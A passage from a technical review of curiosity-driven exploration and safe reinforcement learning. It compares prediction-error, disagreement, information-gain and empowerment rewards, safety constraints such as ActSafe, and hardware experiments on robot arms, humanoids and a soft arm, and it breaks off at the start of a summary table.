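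r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the observation, f is the target network and f̂ is the predictor. The numbers in the list are arbitrary, but a network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so a large prediction error suggests that the observation is unfamiliar. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many images of 0 and a varying number of images of another digit, and its error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples rose.

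The fixed target removes much of the noise problem. A forward model can never learn to predict the next coin toss, but the predictor only has to give the right list for heads or tails once the coin has landed. After enough tosses it can do this, and the reward disappears even though the coin is still random. Because the predictor can have the same structure as the target, its errors also don't come from a model that is too simple for the task. However, a television with an endless supply of new photographs could still attract the agent, since the predictor has not trained on the next one.

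Burda and colleagues compared random network distillation with an agent that differed only in its prediction task. This agent had to predict the target network's output for the next observation from the current observation and action. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a temple full of traps, it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game used sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action, so near the boundary the agent could not know whether one more step would take it into the next room. Its average final score was 400, compared with 8,152 for random network distillation.

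The agent with random network distillation escaped this trap, but once it had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game. They suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience, which keeps the curiosity reward for them high. Dying may also keep these states rare, because it cuts short the agent's time in them.

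A plot of the reward during one episode of Montezuma's Revenge fits this explanation. Among the spikes Burda and colleagues identified, eight occurred when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, four when it lost a life, and only two when it picked up an object.

The two observations are hard to compare. The agents that avoided death had no task reward, while those that jumped over skulls did. Their curiosity rewards also differed, and random network distillation is not one of the three alternatives to prediction error that this report focuses on. Neither paper reports how often agents died or came close to hazards, and an agent that can repeatedly jump over a skull may be skilful enough to survive most of the time. Still, random network distillation shows that a reward can work well despite one kind of noise and still leave an agent repeatedly jumping over skulls.

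### What a game over costs

How strongly an agent avoids death depends partly on how its designer calculates the return, which is the expected total of future rewards. Episodic returns stop at "game over", so an agent that dies loses all the reward it could still expect. Continuing returns include rewards from the next game, so the agent loses only the difference between what it could expect from where it was and what it can expect from the start.

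Suppose an agent expects a curiosity return of V from its present position. If it dies, it needs k steps to get back there and sees nothing new on the way. With continuing returns, the death reduces its expected return by (1 − γᵏ)V. The loss is small when k is small, for the same reason that a robot loses little return from a quick repair. The table shows the loss as a share of V.

| Steps needed to get back | Continuing, γ = 0.99 | Continuing, γ = 0.999 | Episodic |
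|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 100% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 100% |

An agent whose returns continue after death therefore has little reason to avoid dying near the start of the game, especially if it plans far ahead.

Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-game signal from their large-scale study because it can give away information about the task. An agent that receives 1 point for every step it stays alive gets a high score in Breakout without any curiosity. If rewards are negative, the agent instead tries to end the game as soon as possible. Some rewards designed to ignore noise can be negative, such as AMA's reward when it subtracts twice the predicted noise. With episodic returns, such a reward could encourage an agent to die early.

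Continuing returns also helped the agents explore. In Montezuma's Revenge without a task reward, agents using random network distillation found more rooms with continuing returns than with episodic ones. They found still more when Burda and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, and one run reached 21 rooms.

Task rewards create a different problem. With continuing returns, an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Burda and colleagues therefore used episodic returns for the task reward and continuing returns for curiosity, and had the agent estimate the two separately. Ignoring the discount for a single step, the cost of dying for such an agent is

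V_task(here) + V_curiosity(here) − V_curiosity(start)

If these three values are 6, 3 and 2, the agent loses 7 by dying. Once it has collected every task reward it knows how to reach, the first value falls to about zero, and it loses only about 1 by dying. This may be another reason the agents turned to the skulls when they did.

A robot's designer has to make the same choice. Ending the return when the robot breaks gives it the strongest incentive to protect itself but, like foresight, does not keep it from breaking wine glasses or hurting people.

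### Counting deaths on ice and lava

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tests information gain more directly. The agent explored a grid with ordinary floor, slippery ice and lava. It could not control where it ended up on ice, and falling into lava killed it and ended the episode. To leave its starting corner, the agent had to pass through a gap between walls and lava. It could then reach a larger area by a short route over the ice or by a longer, more reliable one.

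Mantiuk and colleagues ran each agent five times for 10,000 steps, with a simple model that counted what followed each action. The information-gain agent discovered the most states, but it often died. It kept going onto the ice to learn how it would slide, and sometimes slid into the lava.

The information gain reward for the ice should eventually fade, as it did for the coin, but the agent may die first. It can learn what happens on ordinary floor from a few steps, but it needs many more on ice to estimate the odds of sliding in each direction, and each extra visit risks death. If every visit to an icy cell had a 10% chance of ending in the lava and the agent needed 20 visits to learn the odds, it would have about a 12% chance of surviving them all.

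Mantiuk and colleagues also tested empowerment, an intrinsic reward for being in control. It is the mutual information between the agent's actions and the states that follow, which measures how much the choice of action determines what happens next. An agent with three actions that lead reliably to three different states has an empowerment of log 3, or about 1.1 nats. If all three actions lead to the same random mixture of states, its empowerment is zero.

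An agent that sought only empowerment stayed in its starting state and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death than the agent rewarded only for information gain. The combined agent avoided uncontrollable places once it had recognised them. The benefit was smaller when the agent had to learn its own representation of the grid from images.

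Empowerment worked as a safety measure because losing control led to the lava. On a tabletop, a robot can cause harm without losing control. It has excellent control over a thin glass in its gripper, including whether to crush it. Empowerment gives the robot no reason to keep the glass intact, so protecting it requires a description of the harm itself.

### The same uncertainty as a reward and a warning

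With a safety constraint, the designer defines a cost for each harmful event, separate from the reward, and sets a limit, d, on the expected total cost of an episode. The robot can then seek any reward as long as it stays within the limit. But while it is still learning, it can't yet predict the cost of its plans.

ActSafe is an algorithm for this situation, and As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, tested it against OPAX. The objective of OPAX, the information-gain planner from Sukhija and colleagues, contains no cost. ActSafe also explores wherever its model is most uncertain, but it uses the same uncertainty a second time to check whether a plan is safe. In each episode it looks for a policy that solves

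maximise E[ Σₜ ‖σ(xₜ, aₜ)‖ ], subject to max E[ Σₜ c(xₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where σ is the model's epistemic uncertainty and c is the cost. In the first part, the algorithm is optimistic in the same way as OPAX. In the second part, it is pessimistic, like Kosoy's agent: the maximum is the highest expected cost that any model still consistent with the data predicts.

A motor that swings a pendulum, with a speed limit of 6, illustrates how this changes a robot's choices. The figures are invented.

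| Swing | Predicted top speed | Range the model allows | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 4.8 to 5.2 | None |
| Gentle and new | 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 | ActSafe |
| Firm and new | 5 | 3 to 7 | ActSafe without pessimism |
| Hard and new | 7 | 4 to 10 | OPAX |

OPAX chooses the hard swing because its outcome is the most uncertain. A version of ActSafe without pessimism, which uses only the average prediction, rules out the hard swing but accepts the firm one because its average predicted speed of 5 is below the limit. The full algorithm also rejects the firm swing because its speed could reach 7, so it takes the most uncertain swing that is safe under every plausible model.

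The robot also learns about firmer swings from gentle ones. If the range for the firm swing narrows to between 4.2 and 5.8, ActSafe can try it. As and colleagues call this expanding the safe set. The hard swing will stay off limits if its true speed is 7, because more data can only confirm that it is too fast.

### Results on the pendulum and the cart-pole

In the pendulum task, the cost at each step was the amount by which the angular speed exceeded 6, and the total was limited to zero. In the other task, cart-pole, which has a pole on a sliding cart, the agent incurred a cost whenever the cart was more than 0.5 from the centre, and the total was limited to 0.75. Each algorithm explored for ten episodes with a Gaussian-process model, then used the model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright.

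ActSafe had no safety violations during exploration, while OPAX and the version of ActSafe without pessimism both broke the limits. In the pendulum task, OPAX and ActSafe both covered the range of positions and speeds well, but only ActSafe stayed inside the safety boundary.

OPAX's violations are unsurprising because it was not given the safety limits. The version without pessimism is more informative because it had the same cost function and curiosity reward as the full algorithm. A cost function that identified harmful outcomes was not enough to keep it safe. It also had to account for possible errors in its predictions.

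However, pessimism led ActSafe to settle at a lower reward than the other two when the agents later used their models to swing up the pendulum or pole.

In a harder version of cart-pole, the safety constraint seemed to help learning. The agent received a task reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was near the centre. ActSafe learned the task after 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX failed after 1 million but succeeded after 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe reached the rewarding states sooner because it had a smaller region to explore, while OPAX spent part of its time in unsafe states. A constraint can help in this way only if the useful states lie inside the safe region.

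Another comparison of ActSafe and OPAX used a simulated humanoid that had a ready-made walking controller and had to walk through a field of poles. Each pole it hit added 1 to the total limited by the safety constraint, as did falling over. ActSafe broke the constraint much less often than OPAX and performed about as well at the task.

### What the guarantee assumes

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. The proof depends on several assumptions:

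- The designer knows the cost function. The agent has to learn how the world moves, but not what counts as harm.
- The agent starts with at least one policy that is already safe, perhaps from a simulator or human demonstrations.
- The model's error bars are reliable, as OPAX's guarantee also requires.
- Small changes in state or action lead to small changes in what happens next and in its cost, and the noise is Gaussian with the same spread everywhere.

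A spinning pendulum fits these assumptions fairly well, but a wine glass does not, because a slightly stronger squeeze can break it and a slightly longer push can knock it off the table. The designer would also have to define the cost of a broken glass and give the robot a way to recognise one.

The limit applies to the expected cost, so it permits rare disasters. With a limit of 25, a plan with a 1% chance of causing a cost of 2,500 is just within the limit. A designer who wants to rule out such plans has to assign the disaster a higher cost or set a lower limit.

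The proof also gives an upper bound on the number of episodes ActSafe needs to perform almost as well as possible within the region it can safely reach. This bound grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. The experiments needed only ten episodes, so the bound is far too high to be a practical estimate.

Even in the pendulum and cart-pole tests, the program only approximated the algorithm in the proof. For each plan, it simulated a limited number of possible futures, took the worst, and added a large penalty if that future exceeded the limit. The absence of any cost is therefore an experimental result, not a direct consequence of the theorem.

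### Camera images and the unpenalised warm-up

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of world models. Disagreement among the models served as the curiosity reward, and the planner also added it to the predicted cost:

pessimistic cost = predicted cost + λ × disagreement

Suppose a plan has a predicted cost of 20 and a total disagreement of 3, and the limit is 25. If λ is 2, the pessimistic cost is 26 and the planner rejects the plan. If λ is 1, the pessimistic cost is 23 and the planner accepts it. According to theory, a suitable λ makes this estimate genuinely pessimistic, but As and colleagues treated λ as a setting to tune.

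Most of these tests took place in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while keeping its safety cost within a limit. The limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot could have some accidents and still count as safe. ActSafe broke the limit much less often than the methods it was compared with. One of these, LAMBDA, performed slightly better at the tasks but incurred a much higher safety cost. In three harder tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe exceeded the limit only once.

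These results exclude the beginning of training. A neural network with random weights cannot predict which actions are safe, so every agent first spent 200,000 steps collecting data and calibrating its model, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. This warm-up, which As and colleagues compare to a period of supervised practice, was only 4% of the 5 million training steps, but a physical robot taking one action per second would need more than two days to complete it. Someone would have to keep the robot's behaviour safe by other means during that time.

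In one experiment, an agent explored a simulated environment for 300,000 steps, then moved to a second in which the motor and the floor behaved differently. The agent did not always make the transition safely without pessimism and a planner designed to stay within limits. Pessimism sometimes made the agent worse at its task.

When the curiosity reward and the safety warning both depend on disagreement, both disappear if all the models wrongly agree that the locked drawer will open. If the robot later has a task that involves the drawer, it may pull hard enough to break the handle, and the pessimistic cost will not stop it.

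### Other ways to limit the attraction of uncertainty

*ActSafe* keeps its reward and constraint separate, but uncertainty can also serve only as a warning. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this for simulated cars. It calculates a prediction error like that of a curious agent but does not reward the car for it. Instead, the error lowers the threshold at which a safety system intervenes:

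τₜ = τ_max − ρ(Cₜ)(τ_max − τ_min)

Here Cₜ is the prediction error, and ρ rescales it relative to recent errors. If the threshold can vary between 0.2 and 0.8, a rescaled error of 0.5 sets the threshold to 0.5, and a rescaled error of 1 lowers it to 0.2. So the car becomes more cautious when its model predicts the road badly.

Noise is less of a problem when prediction error serves as a warning rather than a reward. If a patch of ice makes the car slide unpredictably every time, a curiosity reward based on prediction error would keep encouraging it to drive there, whereas a warning based on the same error would keep it cautious, which may well be appropriate. But harmless noise such as falling leaves could trigger unnecessary interventions, and the error is available only after the car has acted.

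*Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) instead rewards the agent for staying near a chosen, intermediate level of uncertainty, at the edge of what its existing data cover. If the reward is simply highest at that level, the agent can stop at one point on the edge and stay there. The paper's method adds a direction to the reward, so the agent travels around the edge and collects data along the way. Such a reward limits how far the agent goes into the unknown, but uncertainty is only a stand-in for danger, since a robot's model can predict with little uncertainty that squeezing harder will break a glass.

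### Stricter limits and slower learning

Results on the harder cart-pole task suggested that a constraint can speed up learning by keeping an agent out of useless regions. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, found that a constraint has a drawback when the aim is to learn about the whole range of possible actions.

The simulated vehicle moved on a plane and had to stay inside a square 20 units wide. Random disturbances, like gusts of wind, pushed it around, most strongly in one area. On each trip, it accelerated in one direction and then another before a controller steered it back. It had to end the trip within 2.5 units of the centre, where it could start again. The method jointly learned how the vehicle moved, how likely it was to stay inside the square, and how likely it was to end where it could start again.

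The reset condition addresses irreversible states directly, while an ordinary limit on cost does so only if the designer includes them. Brogat-Motte and colleagues point out that operators can often reset a chemical reactor only early in a process, before an irreversible reaction has occurred. A robot could use a similar condition to avoid pushing a ball under a cabinet, even though this would not damage the ball.

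At each step, the method chose the most uncertain trip whose estimated probabilities of safety and reset were still high enough after subtracting a margin for uncertainty. Brogat-Motte and colleagues compared risk limits of 10%, 30% and 50% with exploration without a limit, using 1,000 trips for each. Stricter limits slowed information gain and reduced the variety of trips the method tried. The mean squared error of its safety predictions across randomly chosen trips was 0.70 with a 10% limit, 0.52 with 30%, 0.37 with 50%, and 0.002 with no limit.

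These errors are large, since always guessing a probability of 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. The likely reason is that the method's estimates fall towards zero for trips unlike any it has tried, so it treated many safe trips as almost certainly unsafe. This kind of error is reasonable for a cautious robot, but the robot may never discover how much it could safely do. Exploration can stop if the robot can reach a safe region only through trips that are too close to the limit.

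Even the strictest setting required only a 90% chance that the vehicle was inside the square at each moment of a trip. Its chance of staying inside for the whole trip could be lower, because it might leave at different moments on different attempts. A 10% risk may be acceptable for a simulated vehicle, but it is too high for a robot near a person.

### Falls and worn gears

A constraint can protect only against the kinds of damage its designer includes, and reducing one kind may increase another. In *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) found this trade-off in a simulation of Leo, a small two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology. All their agents learned to walk from a task reward rather than a curiosity reward, and differed only in how they chose actions, mostly in how they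 added random variation.

Leo's gearboxes wear out when the motors repeatedly reverse direction. When the real robot has no preprogrammed controller to learn from, its gearboxes last only about five minutes of learning. Koryakovskiy and colleagues therefore used a simulator to estimate wear and count falls. The table gives averages over 50 runs for five of the nine methods. A wear of 1 means a gear has reached the end of its predicted life.

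| How the robot chose its actions | Gear wear | Falls | Walking reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the action it considered best | 68.7 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| A completely random action 5% of the time | 79.1 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| Motor voltage within one level of the last | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| Motor voltage within two levels of the last | 4.9 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| Best action plus slowly varying noise | 58.3 | 15,919 | 3,501 |

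Limiting each voltage change to one step on a seven-level scale almost eliminated the wear, but the robot fell more than twice as often as when it always took the action it considered best. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a robot sometimes has to reverse a motor quickly to catch itself. Allowing changes of two levels greatly reduced falls and added only a little wear. Of the methods compared, the one that learned to walk best also fell most often.

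If a safety constraint for Leo counted only falls, the robot could satisfy it with rapid corrections that destroyed its gears, while a constraint on wear alone would let it move smoothly but keep falling over. A designer who includes both must decide how many falls to accept to prevent one broken gearbox, which depends on the hardware. Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend the smoother methods for Leo because its aluminium gears are fragile, but hardened steel gears could tolerate more reversals.

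## Physical robots exploring by disagreement or information gain

Falls and worn gears cost nothing in simulation but are expensive to repair on a physical robot, so researchers protect the robot before letting it explore. They may restrict its movements, put a separate controller between the exploration program and the motors, or have someone nearby to put objects back in place. These precautions make the experiments possible, but make it hard to tell how much harm the reward would have caused without them.

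### Touching objects on a table

Pathak and colleagues tested their disagreement reward on a Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints, at a table in view of a fixed depth camera. Each run began with three objects on the table, few enough that an arm moving at random would usually miss them. Frequent contact would therefore show that the arm had learned where to reach. The researchers trained the robot with 20 objects and kept another 10 for testing. They replaced the objects on the table by hand after every 100 interactions, or sooner if none remained in front of the arm.

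For each action, the arm chose a point on the table, an angle of approach, and whether to push with closed fingers or grasp with open ones. With 224 × 224 points and 16 angles for each type of movement, it had about 1.6 million possible actions. Five models predicted features of the next camera image, and the arm looked for the action on which their predictions disagreed most.

After 700 interactions, the researchers tested the arm on 80 actions with objects it had never seen. It touched an object in about 67% of them, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for prediction-error curiosity.

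However, the two curious policies also differed in how they were trained. The disagreement policy learned from the derivative of its reward, while the prediction-error policy used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that tries actions and makes the rewarding ones more likely. With 1.6 million possible actions and only 700 interactions, REINFORCE had very little data to learn from.

In a simulated version of the task with one object on the table, Pathak and colleagues trained policies on the disagreement reward using either its derivative or REINFORCE. The version that used the derivative learned about ten times as fast, which suggests that the training method matters a lot. They also say the prediction-error policy on the real arm collapsed, which fits its score of 1%, far below random. A fairer test of the reward would have also used REINFORCE to train the real arm on disagreement.

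A policy cannot learn from the derivative of prediction error in this way, so faster training is a real advantage of disagreement, though separate from ignoring noise. The experiment had no deliberate source of noise, so it does not test whether disagreement helped the arm ignore noise.

The list of actions also worked as a safety measure, although Pathak and colleagues do not present it as one. The policy could not set how hard the arm pressed or how fast it swung, and it could aim only at the table. These limits helped because the arm looked only one action ahead, so it could not take into account how an action would affect its later learning. If the arm pushed an object out of reach, a person put it back.

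### Knives and pots in a play kitchen

The models in the Sawyer experiment predicted the whole scene, which can waste exploration on the robot itself when it takes up much of the camera image. Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) encountered this problem in *ALAN*, which used a Franka arm in two play kitchens, each about a metre wide, deep and high. They compared their method with LEXA, an earlier method that explores wherever its world model is uncertain, and found that LEXA tended to collect data about the arm's appearance instead of the objects.

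ALAN avoids this by rewarding the arm according to a "change image". The system erases the robot from the current camera image and from the first image of the attempt, then marks the pixels that differ. An ensemble of models predicts what the next change image will look like. The planner looks for actions that score highly on two quantities:

- the variance among the ensemble's predictions, which is disagreement about how objects will move
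- the predicted amount of change, regardless of how well the models understand it

The variance shrinks as the models learn, but knocking over the same pot for the tenth time can earn as much reward for the amount of change as it did the first time. ALAN therefore only partly rewards learning, and the arm could keep returning to an object that moves at random even after the models agree.

Mendonca and colleagues had the arm explore six parts of the kitchens separately, with 100 to 150 attempts per part and 20 steps per attempt. An object detector helped the arm start each attempt close to the chosen object. For four of the six parts, they later gave the arm a photograph of a goal, such as an open fridge. The arm found recorded attempts that came close to the goal, refined their actions and tried to repeat them. The table shows how often it succeeded.

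| What the arm explored for | Cabinet | Knife | Fridge | Top shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the whole scene (LEXA) | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Amount of change only | 70% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Amount of change and disagreement about it (ALAN) | 100% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The methods in the last two rows used the same kind of planner, so comparing them isolates the effect of disagreement better than the Sawyer experiment does. Disagreement made the most difference with the knife, which the arm had to pick up. It made no clear difference on the top shelf, where a less precise movement was enough. Each percentage comes from only ten trials (two plans, each run five times), so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

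People reset the kitchen when the knife or pan had fallen, or "for safety reasons", but Mendonca and colleagues do not report how often this happened with each method. During exploration, they counted pushing, lifting or knocking over the pot as a success. This makes sense for an empty pot in a play kitchen, but knocking over a pot of boiling soup would be an accident.

The change image also affects which kinds of damage influence the reward. A smashed glass would alter many pixels and might score highly on both quantities, but a bent gripper would not directly affect the reward because the system erases the robot from the image.

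### A humanoid drawn to its own limits

The iCub is a child-sized humanoid robot that uses cables to move its shoulder joints. Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014), in *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, warn that a controller "can and will" break these cables unless it deliberately avoids self-collisions and poses that the cables do not allow. They therefore put a protective program called MoBeE between the curious agent and the motors. The agent could choose only a target pose, q*, and MoBeE moved the joints according to

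M q̈ + C q̇ + K(q − q*) = Σ fᵢ

Here q is the current set of joint angles, and M, C and K are constants for mass, damping and stiffness. The left-hand side makes the arm behave as if a damped spring were pulling it towards the target. The terms fᵢ are artificial forces that push the arm away from joint limits, collisions and poses that its cables do not allow. The agent could set a dangerous pose as the target, but these forces would stop the arm or make it settle somewhere else.

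In the first experiment, the agent controlled four joints of one arm. It could choose among 81 poses, with 16 possible targets from each, giving 1,296 combinations of starting pose and target. For each combination, it counted where the arm ended up and used the counts to estimate the probability of each outcome. Its reward was the information gain from each attempt. Frank and colleagues set the initial counts so that the agent expected every movement to have a good chance of reaching its target. They give these examples of how the reward changes:

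| What happens when the robot repeats a movement | Starting reward | After one try | After two tries | After three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reaches the target every time | 0.0589 | 0.0201 | 0.0095 | 0.0052 |
| It always ends in the same unexpected pose | 0.0589 | 0.0487 | 0.0196 | 0.0103 |
| It ends in a different unexpected pose each time | 0.0589 | 0.0487 | 0.0345 | 0.0283 |

All three rewards fade, but after three tries the unpredictable movement still earns more than five times as much as the reliable one.

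Over 4,000 movements, Frank and colleagues compared the curious agent with one that acted at random and one that always chose the movement it had tried least often from its current pose. The curious agent tried every movement in about half the time the least-tried strategy needed. It also repeated a few movements far more often than the rest, and these were the ones that ran the arm into its cable limits.

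When MoBeE's forces deflected the arm into an unexpected pose, the agent received a larger reward, which helped encourage these movements. MoBeE also let the agent repeatedly study movements that might otherwise have snapped a cable.

The agent planned ahead with a discount factor of 0.9, but it had no reason to avoid the limits because its model contained only poses and could not represent a broken cable. This corresponds to p = 0 in the earlier calculation about a dangerous push, meaning that the agent's planning included no risk to its future learning.

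In the second experiment, separate agents controlled the torso and the two arms while the robot sat or stood at a work table. No agent had information about what the others were doing. When the torso leaned forward, the table blocked arm movements that had worked before, so the outcomes looked random to the agents controlling the arms. The rewards for these movements faded slowly. During 18,000 movements, which took just over two days, the robot repeatedly returned to the table and explored its own limits in between.

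Frank and colleagues say the robot often touched the table. But MoBeE's artificial forces pushed the hands away from the surface, and the low poses brought a hand or elbow within 2 cm of it. In some of these apparent touches, the robot may therefore have met those forces instead of the table.

Frank and colleagues expect that if a designer replaced the curiosity reward with a reward for reaching a goal, the robot would use the same knowledge to plan around unpredictable areas, because movements there often fail.

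### Bending a soft arm

A soft robot is less likely than a rigid one to hurt people or break what it touches, but its movements are harder to predict. Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, used disagreement to learn how a silicone arm bends when the air pressure in its six chambers changes. Their method, SoftAE, trains five networks and, like OPAX, plans for the most informative outcome that is plausible under their predictions. The planner chose new pressures once a second, and a lower-level controller regulated the chambers ten times a second.

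Optimistic planning helped because a soft arm tends to return to its resting shape. In simulation, random commands largely cancelled each other out, so the arm stayed near that shape. SoftAE found command sequences that bent it much further. Random exploration was still much worse than SoftAE at reaching a distant target, even with five times as much practice.

Exploration on the physical arm took 100 episodes of 200 steps, or about 6.5 hours. Zheng and colleagues repeated it three times and compared SoftAE with random exploration and with a method trained to reach one nearby target. All three methods did about equally well on the nearby target, but SoftAE did better on a target near the edge of the arm's range. Over 20 random targets, SoftAE missed by 2 mm on average and by at most 4.7 mm. The method trained for one target missed another target by 49.4 mm.

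These results show that exploring by disagreement can produce a useful model of a real machine despite noisy sensors and delayed responses. The hardware experiment did not include another curiosity reward, so we cannot conclude from it that disagreement handles noise better than other curiosity rewards.

Zheng and colleagues tested collisions with obstacles only in simulation. A model trained without obstacles predicted that the arm would pass through a rigid ball because, as with the locked drawer, it lacked the relevant experience. After exploration with the ball in place, the model correctly predicted how the arm would bend against it. The arm had to hit something before its model could predict the collision. That is acceptable for a soft silicone arm and a simulated ball, but it would be unsafe for a metal arm that could hit a person's head.

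Another simulated test subtracted a cost for effort from the reward:

rₜ = ‖σ(xₜ, aₜ)‖ − c ‖aₜ‖²

where σ is the ensemble's uncertainty, aₜ is the command and c sets the price of effort. With c between 0.25 and 0.75, SoftAE learned as well as it did without the cost. Two other planners, which used the average prediction or sampled possible outcomes, became cautious and learned much less. With c at 1, SoftAE also became cautious in some of its 20 runs.

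SoftAE's persistence helps it learn, but it could be a problem if the penalty on movement represented wear or danger. An optimistic planner can choose a heavily penalized movement because it assumes the movement will be unusually informative, so a penalty that restrains another planner may have little effect on it. ActSafe, by contrast, uses optimistic estimates of what it will learn but pessimistic estimates of harm.

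### A foot button and a cymbal

The robot in Hester and Stone (2015), *Intrinsically motivated model learning for developing curious robots*, had much less opportunity to damage anything. It was a Nao, a small humanoid, which stayed seated and moved two joints in its right shoulder. Each action changed one joint by 8 degrees or did nothing, and the robot took three actions a second. It could reach a button on its foot and a cymbal beside it, or bring a pink square on its arm closer to its camera.

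The robot's model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random part of the data. Hester and Stone combined two rewards:

r = 3D + 10δ

D is the sum of the KL divergences between the predictions of every pair of trees. The novelty term, δ, is the distance between the robot's situation and the most similar one in which it has already tried the same action.

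Like other disagreement rewards, D should fade for noise, but it does not detect mistakes that all the trees share. The novelty term makes up for this by sending the robot into unfamiliar situations even when the trees agree. But novelty does not distinguish noise from anything else, so an unusual random reading from the microphone can count as new until the robot has recorded others like it.

The robot explored for 400 steps, or a little over two minutes, in each of 13 trials. It found the foot button in seven of them, while a robot acting at random never did. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 comparisons. The curious robot also brought the pink square much closer to its camera, which recorded nearly twice as many pink pixels.

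Hester and Stone then gave the robot three tasks to perform with the model it had learned. The curious robot did better than the randomly trained robot at showing the camera the pink square and pressing the button, although it always eventually moved its hand off the button. Making a loud noise was harder. The curious robot learned to hit the cymbal in one of five trials, and the randomly trained robot never did.

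Hester and Stone compared curiosity rewards only in simulation, where an agent had to use keys and locks to move through a series of rooms. The agents used the same kind of random forest, so this comparison isolates the reward better than the Sawyer experiment does. Disagreement plus novelty produced a more accurate model than prediction error or learning progress. They suggest that learning progress responded too slowly, because by the time the agent could tell that its model of an area was improving, it had already learned that area.

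### A room that changes

None of the experiments with these five robots added noise to test whether the reward would ignore it. An experiment in de Tinguy, Remmery and colleagues (2023), *Learning to Navigate from Scratch using World Models and Curiosity*, comes closer, because the room changed while the robot was exploring. The robot was a wheeled TurtleBot with a camera and a world model. At each step it moved forward 25 cm or turned 10 degrees. A depth sensor cancelled any forward movement that would cause a collision. After each episode, a separate navigation system took the robot back to its charging station.

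The robot did well in a space of about 2 by 4 metres where nothing moved. In one run, it covered more than 80% of the area in 140,000 steps, or roughly 23 hours of driving. A second run was slower and reached the farthest part only after 250,000 steps. In a room of 10 by 23 metres, where the lighting varied and some obstacles moved, the robot covered only 60% of the area in 600,000 steps and mostly revisited the area around its charger.

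The world model still predicted objects in their old positions, so the robot treated a chair in a new place as a new area to explore. The battery also limited exploration to ten minutes before the robot had to drive back, and the room was almost 30 times as large as the small test area. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the lost coverage came from the changes in the room.

The reward itself may also have contributed. De Tinguy and colleagues describe it as an approximation of information gain:

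rₜ = KL( q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁) ‖ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) )

Here s is the world model's internal description of the current situation. The distribution p is the model's prediction of s before the next image arrives, and q is its belief about s afterwards. The formula therefore measures how much an image changes the robot's belief about its current situation, whereas information gain as defined earlier measures how much it changes the robot's belief about how the world works.

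Before each toss of a coin, a robot that knows the coin is fair gives heads and tails equal probability. Once it sees the coin land, it is certain of the result. The KL divergence of the second belief from the first is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and it is the same after a thousand tosses. If the world model represents the coin's position accurately, a reward based on this divergence never fades. It behaves like the surprisal of prediction-error curiosity, so a reward called "information gain" does not necessarily ignore noise.

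### Disagreement between large pretrained policies

Many recent robot arms use large policies that are pretrained on thousands of recorded movements and can follow instructions in ordinary language. Training several of these from scratch would cost too much. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, instead made two copies of a pretrained policy and continued training each on the same data in a different random order. The policies they used had between 550 million and 6 billion parameters.

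These policies generate a movement by starting with random numbers and gradually adjusting them. At each stage, a "velocity field" gives the direction of the next adjustment. Römer and colleagues measure how much the two copies' directions differ:

disagreement = average of [s/(1 − s)] × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

where v₁ and v₂ are the two directions and s rises from 0 towards 1 as the movement takes shape, so late differences count for more. They prove that, under certain conditions, the corresponding integral for exact velocity fields equals the KL divergence between the two distributions of movements. This makes the score an estimate of the policies' uncertainty about what to do, whereas the ensembles in the other experiments estimate uncertainty about what will happen.

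Römer and colleagues used the score to choose which tasks and starting scenes a person should demonstrate, rather than as an exploration reward. As with Mentee, uncertainty led to a request for help. On a Franka arm, the tasks were to put a bowl on a plate, stack bowls, and put a toy brick in a drawer and close it. After 150 demonstrations, the arm's average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative way of choosing demonstrations.

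The score can also signal that a robot is about to fail. On the real arm, these signals had a balanced accuracy of 73%, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Using four copies of the policy instead of two raised this to 78%, but calculating each movement then took about two and a half times as long as with the original policy alone.

Across the simulated and real tests, balanced accuracy averaged 72%, and the system gave no warning on 81% of successful attempts. If both figures cover the same attempts, it detected only about 63% of failures. The system also warns of task failure, which is different from harm. A robot that drops a plastic bowl has failed without hurting anyone, and it might be counted as successful even if it closes the drawer on someone's finger.

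### What kept the robots safe

The table brings together what each study measured on hardware and the arrangements that limited damage.

| Study and robot | Exploration signal | Main measurements | What limited damage |
|---|---|---|---|
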